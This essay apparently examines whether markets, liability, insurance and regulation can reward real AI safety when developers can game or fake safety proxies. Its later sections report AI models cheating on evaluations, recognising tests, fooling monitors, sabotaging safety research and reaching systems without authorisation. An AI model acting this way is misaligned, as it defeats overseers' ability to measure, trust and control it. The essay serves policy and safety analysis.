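# Can Market Incentives Make Powerful AI Safe When Developers Can Cheat?

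## What it would mean for markets to steer AI toward safety

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because they malfunction, people misuse them, or they pursue goals their developers never intended. Private companies build and sell most of the leading systems. Economists have long held that market incentives can make products safer, since customers avoid products that hurt them and companies lose business after bad accidents. If this were true of AI, the market would solve much of the safety problem. But hardly anyone outside a company can tell how safe its AI is, so the company may earn more by making its AI look safe than by making it safe.

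A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. As of December 2026 there are only a few, and they are very large and growing quickly. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, days after the company had filed to sell shares to the public, and counted it among the fastest-growing startups of all time. Frontier developers' safety commitments in the United States are mostly voluntary, including the accord on internal controls and audits that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their safety plans and explain how they address catastrophic risk,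 according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI. Fathom objects that these laws still leave developers to judge their own work.

### Three kinds of pressure

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) traces a company's incentives to make safe products to market forces, liability law and regulation. For AI, it helps to replace liability law with a broader category, because liability is one of several mechanisms that serve the same purpose.

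The *unaided market* means customers, investors and competitors acting without any rule aimed at safety. For example, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, says in Fortune (2026) that big businesses may demand an independent audit before they buy an AI model, to be sure of what they are getting.

A *designed market instrument* is a rule that makes safety profitable or harm costly. Examples include liability, compulsory insurance, taxes, tradable permits and markets for licensed private regulators. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes requiring more liability insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. A developer could not deploy the model unless it could get an affordable policy or raise enough capital to insure itself.

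Under *direct oversight*, public officials set requirements and inspect companies, and they can fine a company, order changes or stop a release. For example, a law could require AI developers to give each new model to government testers, who could hold it back.

Designed instruments depend on the state more than the word "market" suggests. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, point out that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is liable for what. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, likewise expect insurance to fail as a safety incentive without liability behind it. Stout (2026), who is wary of broad AI regulation, observes in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that private verifiers need licences, access to company systems and the authority to compel disclosure, so such a scheme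 reorganises state oversight without replacing it. Nearly every serious proposal combines markets with government, so it is misleading to present them as alternatives.

### Proxies, gaming and cheating

Nobody can measure a model's safety directly, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a test score, an audit certificate or a count of incidents. For example, a test might check whether a model refuses to help build a weapon. A developer is *gaming* the proxy if it trains its model to refuse the published test questions and not much else, which raises the score without making the model safer or breaking the rules as written. *Cheating* means raising the proxy by deception or rule-breaking, such as hiding bad results or submitting a more cautious version of the model than the one being sold.

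Cheating also includes behaviour that a model shows only during tests, which the company may not have intended. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a former researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that models increasingly cheat on their evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being tested. A company can therefore publish test results in good faith and still mislead everyone who relies on them.

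An *external cost* is harm to people other than the buyer and seller. If a terrorist group builds a biological weapon with a model's help, most of the victims will be people who never paid for the model and had no say in how carefully its developer tested it.

External cost and poor visibility are separate problems, so solving one does not solve the other. Even if customers could see exactly how safe every model was, they would pay for the safety that protects them and have little reason to pay for the safety that protects strangers. Trout (2025) makes a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that market forces reinforce liability fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own users, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that hurt third parties.

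### Whether to delay a release

Suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, but the model has a fault that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that does $5 trillion of damage. Two more months of testing would find and remove the fault, but would cost the developer $200 million in lost profit. The developer is worth $800 billion and would be bankrupt once its losses reached about $400 billion. The figures for the risk, the company's value and its bankruptcy point come from *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026).

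The expected harm is $5 trillion divided by 10,000, or $500 million, so society as a whole comes out $300 million ahead if the developer waits. But the developer cannot lose more than the $400 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $400 billion divided by 10,000, or $40 million. Waiting would cost it $200 million to save $40 million, so it releases the model. The developer is *judgment-proof*, the legal term for being unable to pay for the harm it causes, and the threat of a larger award has no further effect. Even the $40 million assumes that a court would make it pay for harm to outsiders.

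The gap in actual spending may be smaller than the one between $40 million and $500 million, because the first precautions usually do the most good. When Baker builds that into the model, the company spends $13.3 million on safety, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. That still leaves the public with more than $100 million of expected harm.

Now suppose customers will pay an extra $300 million in total for a model certified as fully tested. By testing fully, the honest developer gains $300 million in sales, loses $200 million to the delay and avoids a $40 million risk. It ends up $140 million better off than if it had released at once, and the public is safe, which is the outcome that believers in market incentives hope for.

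Suppose, though, that a developer could get the same certificate for $10 million by rushing the test and doctoring the report. It would come out $290 million ahead, and the danger would remain. To make honesty more profitable, someone has to impose an *expected penalty* (the penalty multiplied by the chance that the cheat is caught and punished) of more than $150 million. If that chance is 1 in 10, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion. A fine for false reporting also doesn't prevent gaming, in which a developer gets its certificate without lying by using an easy test that the rules allow. Preventing that requires a better test.

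All of these sums except Baker's are invented, and the result depends on them. The honest developer wins if the test is cheap enough or if cheating is likely enough to be detected.

### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on markets comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Buyers, investors, insurers and auditors pay for what they can observe.
2. The safety of a powerful AI system is costly to achieve and hard to observe.
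3. Looking safe is cheaper than being safe.
4. Rivals take business from any developer that pays the full cost of safety.
5. So markets alone reward cheating.

The first premise is close to self-evident. The other three are empirical, and each could be false, or true only under certain rules.

There is decent evidence that AI safety is hard to observe today. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their business customers run or whether the risk controls those customers claim to have exist. Access to developers' models is also limited. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before release instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. Some of this is a matter of choice, since developers could grant more time and better access.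 *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) adds that engineers can stress-test a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant. The difficulty of observing safety may therefore not be inherent to AI.

Whether looking safe is cheaper for developers than being safe depends on who checks them and what happens to those who fail. Lawmakers can probably do more to change this premise than any other.

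The fourth premise rests on the value of speed, since money that a company spends on moving faster cannot also go into safety. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model centred on this trade-off. But Askell and colleagues concede that coming first is not always an advantage, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research at no cost. They also ask why drug companies, which have every reason to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety. If that is right, the premise describes an industry without such rules, and we can infer little from it about one that has them.

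Another objection, from Bryan and Teodoridis's *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024), is that companies competing to sell coding assistants need models that do what the user wants, so ordinary competition may produce more controllable AI as a by-product. The point is fair where customers' wishes and public safety overlap, but a model that reliably follows instructions will reliably follow a criminal's too, unless someone pays for safeguards that the criminal does not want.

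Even if every premise holds, the argument shows that cheating is profitable, but not that every developer cheats. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to examine a kind of worst case, and they say they do not find this picture plausible. The people who run, work for and invest in these companies often care what their products do.

### Two replies

One reply is that the argument is right about market incentives alone, but legislators can change the payoffs. They can make developers pay for harm, require them to carry insurance or punish false reports, until cheating loses money. In the release example, that took an expected penalty of $150 million. But penalties only deter cheating that can be detected, which brings back the second premise.

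The other reply is that companies cheat regulators as well, so nothing in the second or third premise is specific to markets. An official who relies on a developer's own test reports is in much the same position as a customer who does, and may know less about the technology. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, ran to over 100 pages but never mentioned large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The omission reflects a lack of foresight rather than deception, but an inspector who does not know what to look for is easier to fool. Unlike customers, however, officials can demand documents under threat of punishment and can stop a release. How well those powers work in practice is also an empirical question.

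The main positions, in a line each:

- Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to set the required outcomes and oblige developers to buy oversight from competing private regulators that the government licenses.
- Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let developers opt in to private certification and would reward them with protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.
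- Weil puts liability at the centre, with developers paying for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless, and paying extra when a small accident shows that a catastrophe was possible.
- Trout thinks insurers can make developers more careful, provided that government steers the market toward covering catastrophes.
- AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI also publishes, objects to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers and prefers compulsory insurance, which puts the insurer's own money at risk.

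None of them would leave catastrophic risk to the market alone. Even Ball, who thinks a central government regulator is poorly suited to frontier AI, has written, in a passage Baker quotes, that market actors lack "great incentives" to guard against catastrophes. They disagree about which instrument to build and how well it would work against a developer determined to get around it.

Some of them also have a stake in the answer. Clark works at Anthropic. Ball held a fellowship at Fathom, which has since turned his proposal into model legislation. Trout works for an AI insurance startup, though he finished the research before he joined.

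## Why rewarding a measured result invites cheating

Economists ask when cheating benefits the cheater. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. His essay covers tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. In his account, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts.

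### When cheating pays

For a company, the idea comes down to a short condition. Cheating pays when

G > p × F

where G is what the company gains by cheating, p is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, and F is the penalty. The right-hand side is the expected penalty from the release example.

Suppose a company can save $60 million by faking a safety test. The less likely punishment is, the larger the penalty has to be:

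| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter the cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | more than $120 million |
| 1 in 10 | more than $600 million |
| 1 in 100 | more than $6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | more than $60 billion |

If a company worth $3 billion has less than a 1 in 50 chance of being punished, no fine it could pay would deter it from cheating.

This simple version assumes the company cares only about the average result, so halving p and doubling F, or the reverse, changes nothing. A company that dislikes risk will fear a rare, ruinous fine more than frequent small ones that cost the same on average, and a company that likes risk will fear it less.

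Inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only moves it from one party to another. Becker therefore argued that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. He thinks the same saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals so harshly while catching so few. Yet he also cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the size of the punishment, and quotes a judge, Lord Shawness, as saying that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." Becker's explanation is that criminals tend to like risk, but burglars may be a poor guide to how companies behave.

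### Spending on concealment

So far p has been a number that the authorities choose, but a company that cheats can change it too. It can keep bad results out of its files, pay departing staff to stay quiet, or build a product that performs well during inspections.

If faking a test saves a company $60 million, a $700 million fine with a 1 in 10 chance of punishment deters it, because the expected penalty is $70 million. But if the company can spend $20 million on concealment that cuts the chance to 1 in 50, the expected penalty drops to $14 million. Cheating then has a total expected cost of $34 million, so it is profitable again.

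To deter the company now, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. But a larger fine makes concealment worth more. Against a $200 million fine, the concealment would save only $16 million in expected penalties, less than it costs. Against a $2 billion fine, it would save $160 million, which gives the company a reason to buy better concealment. If another $20 million would cut the chance of punishment to 1 in 200, the expected penalty would be $10 million and the total cost $50 million, so the company would still cheat.

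The authorities could instead leave the fine at $700 million and improve inspections until they catch 6% of concealed cheats rather than 2%. The expected penalty rises to $42 million and the total cost to $62 million, so the company stays honest.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can pay to lower their chance of detection and concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, argues that the cost of avoiding a prohibition matters for every kind of offender and offence. Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and a colleague found that raising fines while cutting audits does not always reduce the income taxpayers fail to report.

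A policy of huge fines and few inspectors looks much worse once companies can pay to hide their cheating. This doesn't prove that inspection is always better than fines, because inspection costs money and achieves little if it catches only careless cheats.

### The work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard explanation of gaming, which fines for false reports do not deter. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the exam.

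In the simplest form of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks that are equally tiring per hour. The employer cares about both but can measure only one, and pays a flat wage plus a bonus for measured output. With any bonus at all, only the measured task earns extra money, so the worker puts every hour into it. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will willingly do some work for a flat wage, so removing the bonus does not stop work altogether.

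Imagine a safety team that will work 10 weeks on a new AI model for a flat salary. It can prepare the model for a published safety test or search for faults that nobody has listed. Suppose the value of the work is the number of weeks spent on the test multiplied by the number spent searching, so neither is useful without the other. The team spends 5 weeks on each, and the work is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If the company instead offers a bonus for the test score, the team works 14 weeks but spends all of them on the test. The test score rises, while the value of the work falls to 14 × 0 = 0.

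More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a project is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a flat wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

The result depends on how much the unmeasured work matters. Suppose instead that each week on the test is worth 3, each week of searching is worth 1, and the values are added together. Then the bonus produces 14 × 3 = 42, while a flat salary produces at most 30. Strong incentives work well when the measure captures most of what people care about.

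For cases in between, the model gives a formula. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate is

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an extra week on the test is worth $100,000 and displaces half a week of searching worth $160,000 a week, the best bonus is $20,000. If it displaces a whole week, the formula gives minus $60,000, which means the employer would want to discourage preparation for the test even though it does some good. The tasks can also help each other, as when preparing for the test teaches the team where to search. Then d is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

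The formula concerns honest effort, but the same bonus also rewards dishonest effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. They add that when workers can waste resources manipulating the measure, the employer has to weigh that loss against the extra work a bonus brings.

Governments and customers should not simply stop rewarding safety scores, because developers would still be rewarded for speed. A flat wage works in the model because the worker is willing to do the unmeasured task and has no competing incentive to neglect it. Frontier developers do have a competing incentive, since customers pay well for capable models and early releases. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy fits this case better. An employer can encourage a task that is hard to measure by restricting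 the activities that compete with it or making them pay less. For AI, that could mean limiting how much a developer gains by releasing early.

### Goodhart's law

People often sum up this problem with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The multitask model gives one reason why. While the safety team was on a flat salary, its test score was a decent guide to the rest of its work, because the team spent 5 weeks on the test and 5 weeks searching. Once a bonus rewarded the score, an outsider who had learned this pattern would see 14 weeks' worth of test results and assume that the team had searched hard as well, when it had stopped searching.

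Developers create the same problem when they tune their models to popular benchmarks. It can also arise inside the models, because training rewards an AI system for scoring well on some evaluation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to this case. It proves that if effort is limited and the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, the system will put too little effort into the rest. Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so an evaluation budget that only doubles will cover a smaller share of them. This prediction assumes that a fixed share of the pairs needs separate checking. The theorem gives the direction of the distortion but not its size, which could be small if training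 has given the system good aims of its own.

### How much fraud goes undetected

Nobody can count undetected fraud directly, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it using a period when many companies came under closer scrutiny. In late 2001 a scandal at Enron, an American energy company, destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also audited about a fifth of the large public companies in the United States. These companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. So did journalists looking for similar scandals, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

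The method compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before the scandal and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct among the Andersen clients, then the normal detection rate is the share of other companies exposed divided by the share of Andersen clients exposed. For example, if those shares were 1% and 3%, the rate would be one-third.

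Their best estimate is one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Combining that estimate with the number of known cases, they estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

Both assumptions are open to question. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud to begin with. The two groups also did not differ significantly in 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded. The extra scrutiny surely missed some fraud, which would make the true detection rate lower than one-third. The data are a greater worry because the best estimate pools just 21 frauds that auditors detected with 168 corrections to company accounts, and a correction is not always a fraud.

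 The frauds are also alleged ones, since companies settled the cases before any court could rule on intent.

If the chance of punishment really were one in three, a penalty of a little over three times the gain would deter cheating. Companies cheat anyway, perhaps because exposure does not always lead to punishment, or because the people who decide to cheat do not bear the penalty. Dyck and colleagues point out that managers who own little of their company's stock may break the law even when the company loses by it. A manager weighs this year's bonus against the risk of losing the job later, and hardly considers a fine that falls on shareholders.

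Company accounts also get far more scrutiny than AI safety does. Public companies must have their accounts audited, and specialist lawyers examine financial reports whenever a share price drops sharply. False safety claims are probably detected less often than accounting fraud, although nobody has measured the rate.

People who aren't responsible for finding fraud often expose it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market. Access to information and the prospect of a monetary reward each made people more likely to come forward.

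### Volkswagen's defeat device

An outsider also exposed the best-known case of cheating on a safety or environmental test. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showing that it meets federal emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The German carmaker Volkswagen installed software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected an official test and turned them down in normal driving.

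Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage health, and the 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit.

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* (2017) describes what Volkswagen gained by cheating. Most carmakers cleaned diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution, but the tank and pump took up space that small cars could hardly spare. Volkswagen mostly used a trap that absorbs the pollutants but burns extra fuel to clean itself and hurts performance. Redesigning the cars would have cost millions, and diesels made up only about 0.2% of American passenger cars in 2007. The larger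 Passat did get a urea system in 2012, but Volkswagen programmed it to use little urea outside the test so that owners could refill the tank less often.

The discovery was cheap and partly accidental. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,387 and "Serendipity played a major role," according to slides from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019).

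Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* Two of the three cars were also tested on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times.

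The university's report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. The EPA did not formally accuse the company of cheating until September 2015, when the first of the cars had been on sale for more than six years.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The American Enterprise Institute put the total at $15 billion or more in fines and other costs, or about $25,000 for each affected car in the United States. But a manager who had put the chance of exposure at 1 in 50 would have calculated an expected cost of only about $500 a car.

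Analysts disagree about whether Volkswagen was unusual. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2017 that no other carmaker stood accused of deliberately installing such software, and that cars without it can also pollute more on the road than in a laboratory, because no test reproduces all driving conditions. A later ICCT report on European diesels found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, and took them as a sign that a prohibited device was likely. The ICCT set its own threshold for suspicion, but rates that high make it hard to believe that Volkswagen was the only offender.

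Competition seems to have made cheating on emissions more common. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes a working paper by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who used roadside sensor readings from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. Their models linked stronger competition to more cheating, but stricter standards had almost twice the effect, with each 1% tightening raising the probability of misconduct by 1.72%. That fits Becker's condition, since a stricter standard costs more to meet, which raises the gain from faking compliance while p and F stay the same. However, the sensors recorded only emissions, so the study can only infer who cheated.

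Chopra advises improving monitoring before tightening standards. He estimates from his models that the European Union's decision to double its emission limit after the scandal would reduce misconduct by 9% to 11% in the short run, but would also allow more pollution from cars that comply.

Replacing a market with a regulator does not by itself remove the temptation to cheat. Volkswagen cheated on a government's test, and the Greenville teacher cheated on a state's test without selling anything. In both cases a great deal depended on a result that was easy to fake. Volkswagen's motive did come from the market, where buyers wanted power and fuel economy and could not check emissions themselves, and it took public authorities to make the company pay. But those authorities had been slow to learn. Makers of heavy truck engines had settled similar defeat-device cases in 1998. The EPA announced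 only in 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, that it would add screening for such devices to its oversight.

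## How AI safety is measured and how the measures fail

The engineers who caught Volkswagen could measure the pollution itself, but anyone who wants to reward AI safety has to rely on a proxy. The four main candidates are test scores, the risk reports developers write about their own models, evaluations by outsiders, and counts of incidents.

### Test scores

Tests are fairly cheap to run and easy to compare across companies, and they can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. But a score covers only behaviour the testers thought of, under conditions they set up.

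Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. If it can't, its inclinations hardly matter, so a low score is reassuring as long as the model tried its best. Once a model can do serious damage, safety depends on what it tends to do and how well the developer's safeguards work, and both are much harder to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of such behaviour, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests.

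### Picking the best of many results

The best-documented case of gaming an AI ranking involves Chatbot Arena, which measures popularity rather than safety. The website, launched in 2023, lets anyone type in a request and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each AI model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

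A company can get an unsafe model past a safety test by testing many variants and reporting only the best result. If each variant has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a single variant will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 27 variants, it is 94%.

A company can raise its score by picking the best of several. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of two will on average be 0.56σ above the mean, the best of ten 1.54σ above it and the best of 27 about 2σ above it. With a σ of 10 points, a company gains about 15 points by picking the best of ten.

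Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report it inconsistently. They give about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for twenty in their main text. More variants can produce a smaller gain only if they differ less from one another. By the formula above, the larger gain requires a σ of about 65 points and the smaller one a σ of about 27, so the gain depends heavily on how much the variants differ.

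Their experiment on the live site is better evidence. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a company that can choose which score to publish can rank higher by chance alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

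Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper and replied that any developer could submit more models for testing. A lucky score should also fade as the public keeps voting on the released model. A variant that voters actually prefer will keep its lead, but their preferences may be a poor guide to anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

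The models in that study are long out of date, and testers now face different problems. By August 2026, models scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research that the tests could no longer tell them apart, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Testers also have to deal with models that cheat without anyone at the company telling them to.

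### Models that cheat on their tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in July 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to hack its way to a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment while staying within set limits. AISI counts any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. It used another AI model to search the test records for attempts to cheat.

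The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat, and puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at about 14%. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the test software for the answer. A setup error by the institute made one test impossible to solve. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

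Asking the models afterwards was little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. AISI staff review transcripts by hand and believe that no successful cheat has inflated their published results. But the automated monitor can miss attempts, so the true cheating rates may be higher than measured.

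Also in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour.

A model that cheats on a hacking test looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, which its developer has little reason to want. Cheating on a test of good behaviour would make the model look safer than it is.

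### How an honest developer can be misled

If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the results can mislead even a developer that reports all of them truthfully. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

A developer that sees bad behaviour in a test will naturally try to train it away. The training may succeed, or it may only teach the model to avoid the behaviour in situations that resemble the test, and the test score improves by the same amount in both cases.

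Tests also cover far fewer tasks than a model handles after release. If a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do something disastrous about 100 times a day.

### What developers report about themselves

A risk report is a developer's own written case that its models are safe enough. It can cover things that no outsider would think to test. Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a case where Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. However,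 the developer decides what goes into the report and how to word it.

METR reviewed three sections of Anthropic's reports in 2026. Anthropic gets more criticism from such reviews partly because it allows them, so their results shouldn't count as evidence that it is worse than companies that publish less.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on the risk that AI automates research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It thought the report's evidence did not establish that conclusion. For example, a staff survey had too few respondents to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

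The October review covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the review's findings in detail.

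The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. Anyone who paid Anthropic for that low risk would be paying for a limit on the models' abilities that the company is working hard to remove. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities as a proxy for whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The benchmark omitted some ways of doing this, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models later used such methods in real incidents.

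The reviewers had more information than the public because the private version contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that models were more likely to sabotage safety research in two particular ways. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no cuts and that none of their conclusions changed.

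In November METR returned to the subject of automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version of Anthropic's account understated how much AI had sped up the company's research. In that version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

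This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. Its public statement matched its central estimate, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. The company also gave METR the private version that revealed the difference. Still, the public wording made the situation sound less serious than the private wording did. If permission to release a model depended on an estimate below two, every developer would have a reason to arrive at a number just under two, such as 1.97.

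### Counts of incidents

Incidents really happened, so nobody can dismiss them as artefacts of a test. But the number recorded depends on how hard people look for them.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If a regulator had fined Anthropic for each incident, the company would have saved money by stopping after the first scan.

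Counts also lag behind events. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company apparently knew for many months before the public did.

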